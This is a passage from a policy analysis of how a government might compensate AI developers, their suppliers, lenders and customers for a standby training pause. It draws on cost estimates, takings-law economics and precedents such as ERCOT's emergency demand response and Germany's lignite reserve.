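| Training only | None at first | Up to $20 billion | Up to $20 billion |
| Training and sales of the newest models | $24 billion to $47 billion | $20 billion | $44 billion to $67 billion |
| All data centres | $59 billion | $20 billion | $79 billion, or about $64 billion after savings |

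These totals count a lost training run at its computing cost. They leave out the profit the new model might have earned, because paying for both would repeat the double payment that Germany's constitutional court ruled out.

Past payments were much smaller. Germany agreed to pay its nuclear operators €2.43 billion in 2021, Boeing recorded about US$8.8 billion of concessions to 737 MAX customers between 2019 and 2022, and Canada spent C$3.9 billion on cod aid from 1992 to 2001. Together these come to about US$14 billion at the exchange rates of the time, ignoring inflation. A shutdown of the data centres would cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost that much every month. But if a government covered only about 13% of reported losses, as Germany agreed to, a six-month shutdown would cost it about $10 billion.

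### Why lost sales are a poor measure of the loss

A company that loses a sale also avoids some of the cost of making it, so its lost revenue is normally larger than its lost profit. The gap is especially large for AI developers because they make little or no profit. In the six months to September, Anthropic had revenue of $28.5 billion and an operating profit of about $0.4 billion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

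If a government paid only for lost profit, Anthropic would therefore get very little and OpenAI would get nothing. Neither company would think this fair, because its costs would continue while its sales stopped. Under contracts it can't cancel, Anthropic has to pay for computing power whether it uses it or not (Muppidi and Hirsch 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Like the paint maker, the developers would lose their sales minus whatever costs they could avoid. The size of that loss depends mostly on contracts that outsiders can't read.

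Net losses are an even worse guide. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of it came from convertible notes, a kind of debt that turns into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules made the company record that increase as a loss.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic records the full price of what it sells through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer paid $100 for a model through a cloud company that kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and OpenAI might record $80, though a halt would cost each of them $80. A scheme that paid for lost revenue would pay Anthropic more for the same loss.

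Some of the revenue shouldn't be compensated. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Revenue from customers breaking the terms would be roughly $2 billion over six months.

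Anthropic could survive a six-month shutdown without compensation. It had about $132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June, and six months of costs at the third-quarter rate would use about $35 billion. OpenAI would be in more danger, because it would spend about $42 billion in the same time and was still raising money in November. Paying both companies the same share of their costs would give Anthropic money it could do without and might still leave OpenAI short.

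### The value of being ahead

Sales and profit would not measure what a developer loses by falling behind its rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models improve their successors, and its prospectus says it will lose to competitors if it doesn't manage this. A training pause would stop that work. If the pause covered only American companies, the loss could be far larger than six months of sales.

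Share prices would be a poor measure of what a pause would cost AI companies, because nobody could reliably separate its effect from other large changes in value. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October while its products were on sale. In November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion. A 10% fall in both would be $265 billion, more than three times the cost of a complete shutdown.

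The closest thing to a published estimate covers Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal of its two newest models in June under a government order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central forecast of the company's run rate in May 2027 at $93 billion. It expected most business to continue because Anthropic's coding tool, its fastest-growing product, ran on older models. Before the order, FutureSearch had given a 10% chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $750 billion three months after listing its shares. It lowered that threshold to $627 billion after the order, then raised it to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order.

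So far the estimate has held up fairly well. FutureSearch's central forecast was that Anthropic would price its shares in mid-December, and the company did so on 18 November. But this is a weak test, because the halt was short and affected one company. The halt does suggest that stopping a company's work can frighten investors far more than it reduces sales. Anthropic lost at most about $2.4 billion of sales, while the low end of its forecast value fell by $123 billion. Compensation for lost sales would have done little to reassure investors.

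### Who else would lose money

Developers buy from some very large companies and sell to many small ones, and all of them could ask for compensation. How much each would lose also depends on what the pause stops.

| Who loses | Training stops | Newest models also go off sale | Data centres go dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Some future orders | More future orders | Most new orders, if the halt looks likely to last |
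| Cloud and data-centre owners | Little, if developers keep paying | Commissions on resold models | Rent, unless the contracts protect them |
| Lenders | Little | Some, if sales fall sharply | Possibly a great deal, through defaults |
| Staff | Little pay, but research stops | Some sales jobs | Jobs, if the shutdown drags on |
| Business customers | Little, and service may get cheaper | The cost of moving to older models | The service itself |

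Anthropic's suppliers stand to lose the most. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with companies that include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Broadcom and the chip maker AMD. About half is due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $53 billion every six months. Anthropic now spends about $20 billion on computing every six months. The same shutdown would leave it with a much bigger bill in 2029 than in 2026, unless its sales grew just as fast or it could cancel the contracts.

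Some of the contracts would pass part of the loss on to the supplier. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and from 2027 it can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. If a six-month shutdown began in 2027 and Anthropic gave notice on the first day, it would pay about $3.75 billion for computers it couldn't use. SpaceX would lose the other $3.75 billion it had expected, although it might find another customer once the shutdown ended. An order to switch off the machines might also release Anthropic from paying at all, depending on the contract's terms for government orders, which aren't public.

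Lenders would be next in line. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so a fall in sales could make it default on its financing. Other companies have borrowed to build for Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to raise about $35.5 billion, with Broadcom promising to support part of the debt if the equipment lost value. As of June, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed.

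Business customers would be the hardest group to compensate because there are so many. At the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and some of them may sell products built on Claude. A company that sells such products could lose its own customers, whereas one that uses Claude to summarise meetings would mostly be inconvenienced.

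Staff are fewer but easier for a rival to recruit. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and researchers with no models to train might leave for a country that was still training them.

Adding up everyone's lost revenue would count the same money several times. Google owns shares in Anthropic, rents computers to it and resells Claude. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through Google's cloud, and Anthropic spends $50 of its share on renting Google's computers. If the sale disappeared, Anthropic could claim the whole $100 and Google could claim its commission and the rent, although the customer would have spent only $100. A government that paid Anthropic enough to cover its rent would already have compensated Google for the rent.

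### Letting companies keep earning

The cheapest way to compensate developers may be to let them make money from their training computers. AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would do this by setting a minimum share of computing power that each company must use to serve outside customers. A 100% minimum would amount to a training pause, and any computer not serving a customer would have to stand idle.

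If half of Anthropic's computing now goes to training, a 100% floor would double what it could offer customers. The extra supply would push prices down, but Anthropic could halve its prices and still earn as much as before if customers used all the extra capacity, which they might well do. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its present pace. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of computing power that it secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones. With its training computers free, it could let some of those contracts lapse, so a training pause might improve its profits for a while.

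The floor would help some companies much more than others. A developer with many chips and few customers would have to leave most of its chips idle, and a laboratory with nothing to sell would earn nothing. Permission to keep selling would be worth little to these companies, so they would have the best case for cash compensation.

The AI Futures Project also proposes a version that slows training without stopping it. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. They would normally have to publish the results of that research, or they could hand the research over to nonprofit groups. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, though the group assumes the safety research would also advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of computing would. At Anthropic's current spending, the 25% would cost about $5 billion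 over six months. The extra cost would be lower because some of the safety research the company already does would count.

A company could try to keep making progress under the floor by serving customers in ways that help it train later. For example, it might pay another firm to generate training data with its models, then buy the data back. AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to stop buying AI-generated data and to stop training on what customers send them, and it suggests that auditors with access to the companies' systems check how the companies use their computers. These rules would also cost the companies something, but probably much less than losing their sales would.

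IFP has a similar aim but puts more weight on incentives. Once automated AI research passed an agreed danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computers and researchers to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand AI's effects. IFP wants the government's AI standards centre, CAISI, to write guidelines beforehand that include plans to "preserve the commercial viability of AI companies".

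Neither group proposes cash for halted companies in these plans. AI Futures Project mentions taxes and subsidies only in a list of possible tools. IFP suggests that CAISI could sign contracts with developers to subsidise computing power for their safety teams, which would support work the government already wanted. But subsidies could become expensive if they had to replace a whole training programme. By the rough estimate above, renting all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's training computers for six months would cost around $20 billion, more than two hundred times the $84 million a year that IFP recommends as CAISI's minimum budget. With a floor, taxpayers would pay only for the auditors, because the companies' customers pay for the computers.

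A floor works only if outsiders can tell whether companies are obeying it. Inside the United States, auditors and whistleblowers might be enough. Both groups think that countries that don't trust each other might have to shut data centres down unless they have better monitoring technology. AI Futures Project says each country might temporarily have to switch off most of its advanced chips. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, that could raise the six-month cost from at most $20 billion to more than $60 billion. Monitoring equipment that lets governments stop training without stopping sales could therefore save more than any compensation scheme is likely to pay out.

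## How could a promise of payment be written so that firms believe it and do not exploit it?

If a promise of payment is too generous, developers will spend more on the projects a pause would stop, because somebody else will bear the loss. If developers doubt the promise, they will act as though it did not exist, and the government might as well wait and hand out aid afterwards, as Canada did. Most terms that fix one of these problems make the other slightly worse.

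### What a full refund does to an investment

Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 130, or nothing if a government orders a pause, and the chance of a pause is 40%. The project returns 78 on average (60% of 130), so a firm that bears its own losses won't start it. That is the right decision for everybody else too, because on average the project uses up more than it produces.

Now the government promises to refund the cost if a pause stops the work. The firm gets 130 if work continues and 100 if it stops, an average of 118, so it goes ahead. The project still loses 22 on average, but taxpayers now bear an average cost of 40, which leaves the firm with an expected gain of 18.

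If the government instead promises only 20 for upkeep, the firm's average return is 86 and it still doesn't invest. In this example, the firm invests only if the promised payment is more than 55.

| What the firm gets after a pause | Average return on 100 | Does it invest? | Highest chance of a pause at which it would invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78 | No | 23% |
| 20 for upkeep | 86 | No | 27% |
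| Refund of the 100 it spent | 118 | Yes | Anything short of certainty |
| The full 130 it expected | 130 | Yes | Any |
| 100 from a private insurer, for a fair premium of 40 | 78 | No | 23% |

The last column shows why the size of the payment matters. With a full refund, the firm can ignore the risk of a pause. The upkeep payment does far less damage, though it would still lead firms to go ahead with a few projects that lose money on average (those with a 23% to 27% chance of a pause).

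Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, analysed the same problem for landowners whose property the state might take. An owner who expects full payment for any building on the land has no reason to hold back from building, even if the state is likely to demolish it. They found that if the owner's choices don't affect the state's decision, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. If those choices do affect the decision, neither rule is generally efficient.

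AI developers are probably in the second position, because what they build affects how likely a pause is. A developer that expected no payment might try to grow so important that no government would dare stop it, while one that expected a full refund might worry less about failing a safety test.

Some economists dispute the 1984 result. In the model in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli 2007), landowners authorise how much land the government may acquire, and they invest the right amount whatever the compensation rule. AI developers would not vote on their own pause and would pay only a small part of the taxes that funded the compensation, so the 1984 result probably fits them better.

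### Private insurance instead of public money

A firm that wants protection could buy private insurance instead of relying on government relief. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow 1989) compares the two. An insurer that can see how much a firm has invested charges more for a bigger project, so the firm pays for the extra risk it creates. In the example, a fair premium for 100 of cover is 40, which brings the firm's average return back down from 118 to 78, so it doesn't invest. Government relief has no such premium, because the taxes that fund it don't rise with the size of the project.

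Kaplow shows that this makes public relief inefficient even when insurers can't observe everything and so offer only partial cover. In a companion paper, *Incentives and Government Relief for Risk* (1989), he reaches the same conclusion for relief smaller than the insurance people would have bought for themselves.

His analysis also covers relief in kind, such as exempting existing activities or phasing a rule in slowly. Such relief affects investment in the same way as an equivalent payment, but it is generally less efficient than cash because it also changes what firms do after the rule takes effect. This is a fair argument against letting developers finish training runs they have already started. The argument is weaker against letting them sell existing models, if those models are safe and the pause was never meant to stop their sale.

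Kaplow mentions in a footnote that a lump sum unrelated to the size of the loss causes no distortion. Suppose the government promised the firm 100 after a pause whether or not it had built anything. The firm would expect to gain 18 by investing and 40 by doing nothing, so it would not invest. Paying firms that have lost nothing would be hard to defend to voters, but a flat rate based on a firm's size before the promise would keep much of the advantage.

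There are good objections to relying on insurers. No insurer is known to sell cover against an AI pause, and it would be difficult to offer because a pause would hit every customer at once. Shavell, in *A General Rationale for a Governmental Role*, argues that even a perfectly working private market won't fully cover risks that are large enough, so relief after a disaster can be worth more than the public spending it replaces. That argument applies better to laid-off staff and small suppliers than to a company with $132 billion in cash.

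Kaplow's model also treats the chance of government action as fixed, but a promise might change it. If developers expect no payment, they may lobby so hard that the chance of a pause falls from 40% to 10%. The project would then return 117 on average, and the firm would build it. If the firm were promised 20 for upkeep and the chance of a pause stayed at 40%, it would not build. So a small promise could discourage risky projects better than no promise, provided it weakened the opposition enough to make a pause more likely.

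### The cost of leaving losers unpaid

The legal scholar Frank Michelman made the main case for compensation in 1967, before either of these economic results. He argued that refusing to pay has a "demoralisation cost", which includes the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the work and investment that onlookers will no longer risk. He weighed this against the "settlement cost", the time and effort needed to work out who should get what. In his view, a government should pay when the settlement cost is lower than the demoralisation cost, and should drop the measure if both exceed its benefit.

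Michelman argued that a loss caused by government demoralises people more than an equally large loss from a flood because they can adjust to bad luck, partly by insuring against it, but stay anxious if they think a majority might deliberately exploit them. If that is right, owners will mind most when the government singles them out, when the loss is easy to measure but the government still refuses to pay, or when the public benefit looks doubtful. They will mind less when similar burdens fall on everyone or when they had enough influence to win concessions during drafting.

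On these tests, a general AI pause would give developers only a moderate claim, because they would have plenty of influence over the drafting and would all bear the burden. An order against a single company, like the one that shut off Fable 5, would give a stronger claim, especially if the evidence was thin. Michelman acknowledged a weakness in the demoralisation argument. Nobody can measure demoralisation directly, since those affected may not know how discouraged they are and have every reason to exaggerate.

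Michelman's and Kaplow's arguments can be partly reconciled. A modest payment, made promptly under rules known in advance, could remove much of the feeling of exploitation without refunding the project. Kaplow would still call it inefficient, but the upkeep row of the table suggests the damage would be small.

### Why firms might doubt the promise

Before a pause, promising to pay helps a government secure cooperation with inspectors or reduce opposition in the legislature. Once the developers have stopped, the government already has these benefits, and paying gains it little except a reputation for keeping its promises. The government in power when payment is due may not be the one that made the promise, and may have won an election by attacking it.

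Doubt about whether the government will pay lowers the promise's value to a firm from the start. Suppose that joining a compensation scheme, with its audits and paperwork, costs a firm 5. A promise to pay 20 if a pause happens is worth 8 when the pause is 40% likely, so the firm joins. If the firm sees only a 50% chance that the government will pay, the promise is worth 4 and the firm stays out.

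A law that entitles firms to payment is the simplest remedy, and US courts have enforced such a law against an unwilling Congress. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 promised to share the losses of insurers that set their prices too low in the first three years of its new health insurance markets. Congress then barred the health department from using its general funds for this, and the government paid only a small part of what it owed. The insurers sued, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one, in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States*, that the government had to pay. The claims came to more than $12 billion. But the insurers had waited years, and several smaller ones had collapsed. The ruling also depended on Congress having withheld the money without repealing the promise, so a legislature that expected a pause could repeal its promise before the pause began.

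A contract is harder to undo. Courts made the government pay the savings banks and the oil companies for breaking its agreements with them. The developer has to give something in return, most obviously access for auditors and a commitment to stop at once when ordered. But American officials generally can't sign an open-ended promise to spend money that Congress hasn't approved, so Congress would have to authorise the contracts beforehand, probably with a maximum sum.

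How well a reserve of money protects firms depends on who controls the account. From 1983 until 2014, American electricity companies paid fees into a federal fund for disposing of nuclear waste. In return, the government agreed by contract to start collecting the waste by the end of January 1998, but it still hasn't. The fund holds more than $40 billion, which can't be spent without Congress's approval. The companies have nevertheless won more than $10 billion in damages for breach of contract, paid from a separate permanent fund that covers court judgments against the government. In this case, the contract protected the companies far better than the savings did. For a reserve to reassure an AI developer, an independent trustee would have to hold it, with instructions to pay when a halt order is issued.

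Independent arbitration could keep the government from winning by delay, but only if the arbitrators work to a deadline. Vattenfall's case against Germany went through 47 procedural orders without reaching an award. British construction law offers a better model. Since 1998 either side in a building dispute has been able to call in an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The loser has to pay at once but can get a full hearing in court later. But quick decisions are sometimes wrong, and a government that overpaid a struggling developer might never get the money back.

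Firms also have to believe the limits of the promise. Canada said it would support cod fishers for two years and did so for six. If a developer expects the same generosity, a promise to pay only for upkeep will encourage almost as much investment as a promise of a full refund.

### How Texas pays power users to switch off

Several governments already pay firms to be ready to stop, and one of the best-documented schemes is on the Texas electricity grid. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), buys an Emergency Response Service from power users who agree to cut their consumption in an emergency. *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026) presents to ERCOT's board a report by the consultants Charles River Associates that sets out the terms.

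The year has four contract terms, and each divides the week into eight blocks of hours, such as weekday mornings. Users name the price they want for standing ready in a block, and ERCOT pays everyone whose offer it accepts the same price, capped at $80 per megawatt for each hour. ERCOT buys as much as its budget allows, which is $75 million a year plus up to $25 million for renewing contracts. When ERCOT gives the order, a user has either 10 or 30 minutes to comply, depending on the contract, and stays off until ERCOT lifts the order or the contracted hours run out. Those hours total 24 for the winter term and 12 for each of the others.

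Users are paid for being ready, and most of the time no order comes. A user that pledged 10 megawatts for weekday mornings last winter earned about $119 an hour, at $11.92 per megawatt. But under the 2026 contracts, ERCOT reduces the payment if a user fails a test, is often unavailable or responds badly to an order.

ERCOT used the service in only six years between 2011 and February 2026. During the winter storm of February 2021, users stayed off for about 100 hours on average, roughly four times what a winter contract now requires. So such contracts can cover a short stop, but ERCOT can extend them only if the user agrees and there is money left.

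The scheme has also attracted users who get paid for what they would have done anyway. Cryptocurrency miners use enormous amounts of electricity and switch off when the price rises, as it tends to just before an emergency. They made up 64% of the capacity ERCOT bought for last winter. They can offer a low price because stopping costs them little, and the price for weekday mornings fell by more than half from one winter to the next. When ERCOT last used the service, on 6 September 2023, about 60% of the capacity was already off.

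ERCOT expected this to reach 79% by July 2026, according to its *NPRR Comments* (2026). An operator who ordered a cut of more than 2,000 megawatts might get less than 500.

The rules for measuring a cut made this possible. Most users have to reduce consumption by an agreed amount from their normal level. For steelworks and similar plants, whose consumption naturally fluctuates, ERCOT had created an alternative that only requires them to be below a set level when the order comes. ERCOT measures their readiness by their average consumption over the whole period. A user that has already switched off therefore passes without doing anything. ERCOT found one that had used almost no power for close to half the contract term and still met the standard. Measured interval by interval, it was available 53% of the time.

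ERCOT proposed to let users choose the alternative only if they pass a test. Anyone whose consumption fits one of the normal measures would have to use that measure, and ERCOT would check whether the rest cut back when prices rise. It would also judge each block of hours separately, so that good results on quiet nights could no longer make up for failures on dangerous evenings. Companies that sell the service objected, including Voltus, which argued that the changes would hurt reliable users who don't respond to prices, drive some of them out and raise costs, according to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026). The state's utility commission approved the changes on 5 November 2026 (ERCOT's *NPRR1337* (2026)).

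A developer could exploit an AI scheme in the same way, by collecting payment for pausing a training run that had just finished or for idling computers it had already moved to serving customers. To prevent this, the government would need to know how much training each company was doing in the months before the order and pay only for the reduction.

Texas is also building a separate paid scheme for users of 75 megawatts or more, which includes large data centres. According to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, participants will get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay off for the whole emergency, and the law excludes anyone who already cuts back in response to prices. The same law requires, with some exceptions, that a way to cut off large new users be in place before they connect to the grid, so Texas does not depend on the cooperation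 it pays for. The chairman of ERCOT said some data centres and crypto miners also cut back voluntarily during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026).

### How US federal contracts handle an order to stop

Many US government contracts for goods, services and research contain a standard stop-work clause, which lets an official order the contractor in writing to stop specified work. The contractor must stop that work immediately and take reasonable steps to keep costs down. The order lasts up to 90 days unless both sides agree to extend it, and before it expires the official must either cancel it or end the contract.

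If the official cancels the order, the contractor goes back to work and can ask for a higher price, a later deadline or both, to reflect the extra cost and time. It normally has to claim this within 30 days of the stoppage ending. If the official ends the contract for the government's convenience, the contractor recovers the reasonable costs of the stoppage as part of the final settlement, but not the profit it expected on work it never did.

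A related clause for building contracts is stricter. It covers only unreasonably long delays, excludes profit, and pays nothing for a delay that the contractor caused or would have suffered anyway.

These clauses let a contractor obey first without giving up its right to be paid, which solves the problem that probably lost EnBW its claim in Germany. The deadline also forces a decision, whereas a general ban can continue without one because nobody has to renew it. Setting the price would be harder for an AI pause. The government is the customer in these contracts and already knows what the work costs, but it is not the customer for a developer's next training run and would have to rely on the developer's own figures.

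### How Germany paid lignite plants to wait

Germany used a standby payment to take some of its dirtiest power stations off the market. A 2016 law moved eight units that burned lignite, a soft brown coal, into a reserve between 2016 and 2019. Their combined capacity was about 2.7 gigawatts, around an eighth of the country's lignite fleet. Each unit spent four years in reserve, while its owner couldn't sell its electricity, and then had to close for good.

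The owners kept the plants fit to run. If the grid operators gave a warning, a unit had to be ready within ten days and reach full power within about another day. In return, the owners received what the plant would have earned in the market minus the costs saved by standing idle, according to a formula in the law. The paint maker's loss of 14 a month was calculated the same way. The government estimated the cost at about €230 million a year, or €1.6 billion in total, and electricity customers paid it through their grid charges.

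Critics said that a plant which needed ten days' notice was useless in an emergency, and that the reserve was really a way to pay companies to close old plants. The grid operators did not call on the units for years. After Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the government passed a new law that brought five of the units back into the market. Maintaining them proved useful, though in a different emergency from the one the reserve was designed for.

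The lignite owners had good reason to believe the promise, because the formula was in the law and the money came from customers' bills rather than an annual budget vote. They were also paid regularly while the plants stood idle. The costs were easy to estimate because electricity has a market price and a power station's output changes little from year to year. An AI model that nobody has trained yet has no market price and no steady output to base an estimate on.

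### An outline of terms for AI

These arrangements suggest a fairly modest scheme. Developers would sign contracts under a law passed in advance, submit to checks, stop when ordered, and be reimbursed for part of the cost of their idle training computers. The scheme would depend mainly on eight clauses, each of which involves a choice with a drawback.

A binding order under the standby law should trigger payment, whatever reason the authority gives for it. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Emergency Response Service (ERS)* describes the equivalent trigger as an "actual or anticipated" emergency, and a user cannot dispute whether the emergency was real before switching off. The drawback is that officials could save money by asking for a voluntary pause instead, as they first did with Fable 5. A developer that agreed would not be paid, so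 it would have a reason to refuse and wait for the order.

The simplest way to cover eligible losses is a flat monthly rate for each unit of training computing that the order stops, set well below the unit's full cost, perhaps at half. This pays towards upkeep, leaves out lost profit, and gives developers no reason to sign more expensive contracts. Developers could keep what customers pay them for using their spare computers, which would encourage them to find customers. But a flat rate would favour a company with plenty of customers over a laboratory with none, and no version of it would compensate a developer for losing its lead.

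The cut-off date determines which computers qualify for payment. The German court protected only investments that companies had made between two dates, and a scheme could likewise count only the capacity that a developer had registered before the law was proposed. That would stop developers from rushing to build for the sake of the payment. But computers age quickly, and by 2030 developers would be training on machines missing from a list made in 2027. A cut-off date that moved forward each year, always twelve months behind the present, would keep the list current but bring back a little of the incentive to overbuild.

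A cap on total payments keeps the promise within what a legislature will authorise. On the rough estimate above, six months of idle training computers might cost OpenAI and Anthropic up to $20 billion combined, so paying half would take up to $10 billion. Claims from Google, Meta and others would add to that. If claims exceeded the cap, everyone's payment would shrink in proportion, which would hurt a developer that had borrowed against it. There should also be a limit for each company, or one very large developer could use up most of the money. The harder problem is convincing firms that the cap would hold when a famous company is about to fail and thousands of jobs depend on it.

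A broad exclusion for fault would discourage the reports a government most wants. If a developer lost its payment whenever its own model failed a test, it would have the same reason to keep quiet about the result as the farmer with the sick ewe. A better rule would exclude a company that hid results, broke the safety rules or caused an accident through carelessness, but would still pay one that promptly reported a bad result. Under this rule, a developer whose dangerous model caused the pause could receive public money, which many voters would find outrageous. Lawyers could also argue for years about what counts as careless.

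Companies would have to accept audits to join. The US already makes some poultry farmers pass a biosecurity audit before it will pay them again. Inspectors would need records of how each AI company uses its computers from well before any order to halt, so they could measure the reduction and confirm that training had stopped. Each year, a developer would briefly stop some of its training to test whether the system works, much as ERCOT tests its power users. Because joining is voluntary, a developer with something to hide could turn down the money, so the ban on training must also bind companies that never signed a contract.

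Both the payments and disputes over them should have time limits. Payments could run monthly for six months and continue only if the legislature voted to renew them, and an adjudicator could decide disputes within 28 days. Early payment matters most to the companies with the least cash. The money could run out while the pause is still necessary, and developers might then resume the halted work, as cod fishers said they would go back to sea when their cheques stopped. Open-ended payments would avoid this, but they would put officials under pressure to end the pause to save money.

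A levy on AI developers could fund the payments. If the scheme expected to pay $10 billion after a pause, and the chance of a pause was 10% a year, a fair levy would raise $1 billion a year, which is less than 1% of OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined annual sales. If the levy rose with the amount of training computing a company had registered, it would work much like Kaplow's insurance premium, because a developer that built more would pay more. Taxpayers would also be less likely to see the scheme as a gift to rich companies. Collecting the full $10 billion would take a decade, so if a pause came in the second year, the government would have to lend the rest. Nobody knows the real chance of a pause, and if the levy were based on a guess that was much too low, taxpayers would pay most of the bill.

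## Would a promise of payment make a standby AI pause politically viable?

A promise of payment probably wouldn't be enough by itself. The people who could stop a standby pause mostly say they are worried about something other than money, usually that a competitor or China would carry on while American developers paused. Payment matters more to suppliers, lenders and developers short of cash, and those groups become more important once a pause has begun.

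For a standby pause to work, a legislature has to grant the power, an official has to use it, and the pause has to stay in force long enough to be worthwhile. Different people can block each step, and paying firms would address only some of their objections.

### Why paying the losers can work

By the rough estimate above, a six-month training pause could cost OpenAI and Anthropic up to $20 billion. That loss would be about $59 per person if everyone in the United States shared it equally. Hardly anyone would lobby Congress over $59, but two companies would lobby hard to avoid losing $20 billion, so Congress hears more from them than from the people a pause would protect. A promise to pay half the loss would halve what the companies stand to lose.

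Economists such as Kaplow object that compensating the losers from a reform distorts investment. Michael Trebilcock, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, argues in *Dealing with Losers* (2014) that this matters less if the losers can block the reform, because the choice is then between reform with payment and no reform. Every country that pledged to close a large coal fleet early also promised money, which fits his view but can't show that the money was necessary.

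The United States ended its tobacco quotas this way. Since the 1930s the government had limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, and politicians from tobacco states had protected the system. In 2004 Congress bought out the quota holders, and the quotas have not come back. Cigarette makers and importers paid the cost of about $10 billion through a levy over ten years.

Canada had less success with its dairy farmers, whom it protects by limiting milk production and imports. After signing two trade deals that let in more foreign cheese, the government promised the farmers C$1.75 billion. They accepted the money and kept lobbying, and in 2025 parliament passed a law that stops trade negotiators from offering foreign producers any more access. Unlike the tobacco farmers, who had sold their quotas, the dairy farmers still had quotas to defend. An AI developer paid for a six-month pause would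 be more like the dairy farmers, because it would still have a laboratory to defend from the next pause.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give a reason to expect payment to fail with the most powerful losers. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), they argue that some groups block changes that would make a country richer, even though the winners could compensate them, because these groups fear losing power as well as income. Without power, they couldn't make anyone keep a promise to pay. Acemoglu and Robinson later cited as examples the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary, who resisted railways and factories in the early nineteenth century.

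Much of this reasoning also applies to AI developers, although those rulers were blocking a new technology and a developer would be fighting a limit on one. A developer that falls behind loses its influence over how the technology develops, along with its best staff and its access to governments. Reimbursing it for idle computers would replace none of that. A contract that courts will enforce would at least let the developer collect payment after losing its influence.

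### Passing the power

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions had committed it to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition did not depend on whether someone would cover Anthropic's costs.

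Statements from the autumn support the same conclusion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers slow down, but he distinguished this from halting training. He thought a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, none of which was lost income: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

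In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed pacing AI development and said that moving resources to safety would be worth the cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI was saying that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complaining that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind careless ones (Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026)).

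Companies would probably say this even if money were their main concern. "We need the revenue" is a poor argument for continuing something dangerous, while fear of China appeals to almost every politician. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says about 80% of the computing commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus were reportedly non-cancellable, and argues that this gives the company a powerful incentive against any pause. Money and competition are also hard to separate as motives, because a company that loses its lead will soon lose its customers.

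The companies' actions are better evidence. Anthropic went public on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if security hadn't improved enough by January. As with the pauses earlier in the year, nobody paid Anthropic for the delay. The delay is mild, since smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time.

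Amodei also wants a law that would let regulators block any training run, release or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That power would cover much of what a standby pause needs, and he is asking for it without payment, so a government would not need to pay Anthropic to accept it.

Amodei may still oppose a general pause, whatever the terms. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, even binding every competitor would not win him over.

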